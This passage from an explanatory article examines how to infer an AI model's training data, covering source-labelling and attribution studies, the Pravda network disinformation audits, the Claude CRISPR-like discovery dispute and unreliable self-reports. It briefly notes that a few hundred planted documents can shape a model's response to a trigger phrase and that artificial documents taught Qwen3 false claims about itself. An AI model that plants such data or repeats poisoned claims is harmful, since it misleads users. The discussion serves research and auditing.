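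A third approach is to train a model to name its sources. For *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, including medical conversations and questions about invented authors. When a prompt began with a special token, the models had to follow the answer with a label naming the dataset. On new questions, the labels were right about 96% of the time on average.

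This does not show that the models could observe where their answers came from. A separate classifier with only 1 billion parameters, which also learned to match answers to datasets, did slightly better, at about 98%. The five datasets are quite different, so a model can often predict the label from the subject. The test also counts a label as right if it names the dataset the question belongs to, so a model that learned a medical fact in pretraining would still be marked correct for naming the medical conversations.

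### The supporting document or a similar one

A document about the right subject is easy to mistake for the source of a model's answer. To test this, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine existing models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and rewritten versions of them. Some decoys kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed to answer questions about it. An attribution method succeeded if its first ten choices included a version of an article that supported the model's answer.

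For each model and type of question, the table compares the best of eleven ordinary search methods with a new method that the researchers trained to reject the decoys.

| Question | Best search method | Method trained with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Key words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
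| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

Even the better method failed nearly half the time on average, and more than four times in five when the question was indirect. Tracing a commercial chatbot's answer is harder. Li and colleagues knew that the models had trained on the articles and that the true source was among the candidates, but someone investigating a commercial chatbot usually knows neither. A method that ranks documents will also rank some document first even when the true source is missing. The researchers warn against treating a high rank as proof that a document caused an answer.

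Records kept before training can establish whose text went into a corpus, without any inference from the model's outputs. *OriginBlame*, by Xue (2026), describes software that keeps authors' names attached to their text while developers process the corpus. On 219,555 Wikipedia pages, the software slowed processing by 1.3% to 19%, depending on the tools. Such records don't show what the model learned from the text.

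### A chatbot's politics

A chatbot's left-leaning answers can be weak evidence that its training documents lean left. The documents probably have some effect, but a model could give the same answers for other reasons, such as the preferences of the people who rated its answers in post-training. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probability of left-leaning answers is 0.8 after training on a left-leaning corpus and 0.6 after training on a balanced one. If the two corpora were equally likely to begin with, seeing left-leaning answers would raise the probability of a left-leaning corpus from 50% to only 57%.

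A chatbot's answers are even less useful for identifying a particular corpus, since Ceron and colleagues found very similar political positions in different models' pretraining corpora. If the corpus is public, counting its documents by political leaning is a much better way to learn its politics than asking the chatbot.

### Propaganda sites

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that about a third of the answers it got from ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network. Some commentators took this as evidence that the network had got its articles into the chatbots' training data, a tactic often called "LLM grooming".

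Seven of the ten chatbots linked to the network's articles. A link to an article suggests that the software found it through a web search and put it in the prompt. In that case the model could repeat the claim whether or not it had trained on the site, so the answer is hardly evidence about training. The same false claim also appears elsewhere, including in articles that debunk it.

A second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found much less disinformation. Four chatbots repeated it in 5% of their answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. The researchers think the references mostly reflect a shortage of reliable pages on obscure subjects. The two audits' rates are not directly comparable because the prompts differed, and some of NewsGuard's assumed the false claim was true or asked for an article promoting it.

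Asking the same questions with web search turned off can help show whether false claims came from search or training. If the claims disappear, search was probably responsible. If they remain, the model must have learned them in training, but perhaps from another site. Claims about events after the end of a model's training data can come only from search, the prompt or invention. Influence through training is still possible, since a few hundred planted documents can affect a model's response to a phrase found nowhere else in its training data.

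### Claude's CRISPR-like finding

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a common gene-editing method. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

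The resemblance could have arisen in at least three ways. Claude might have trained on the team's conversations, people at Anthropic might have guided the search, or the agents might have found the system independently. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had a larger role in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. *The New York Times* reported Anthropic's reply that Claude had not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

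A match between two discoveries is weaker evidence than a match between two passages of prose. The enzyme system is in the DNA, so a thorough search could find it even if nobody had told Claude about it. To use invented numbers, suppose that the agents had a 50% chance of finding it if Claude had trained on the conversations and a 10% chance if not. The finding would then raise the probability of such training from 50% to 83%. But if Anthropic's statement had already persuaded us that the probability was only 2%, the finding would raise it to about 9%. The answer therefore depends mostly on how far we believe the company.

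Details that the DNA does not determine would tell us more about the report's sources. If Claude's report had used a name that the Copenhagen team invented, or repeated one of its mistakes, independent discovery would be a poor explanation. The name or mistake could still have come from either training or human guidance. Anthropic's records of its training data and of the instructions to the agents could show which.

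### Asking the model

A chatbot's own account of what it was trained on is unreliable, because a model has no list of its training documents. Its answer may be a standard reply learned in post-training, or it may draw on articles in the corpus about its developer or other chatbots. In the experiments on Qwen3, training on artificial documents was enough to teach the model false claims about itself.

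Suppose a company's chatbot denies having trained on users' conversations 99% of the time when the denial is true and 98% of the time when it is false. A denial would then lower the probability of such training only from 50% to 49.7%. An admission would be somewhat stronger evidence, because it would be twice as likely if the training had happened, but the model might be repeating a news story about another company.

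A model's account of its training data is sometimes correct because its developer published the facts and the model learned them, but then the published documents are the better source. DebugLM shows that special training can make a model's labels accurate on questions like those it was tested on, but a high score on such questions doesn't measure how accurate an ordinary chatbot's account would be. Asking a model to continue an obscure passage from a book is a more useful test of whether it was trained on the book than asking it directly.
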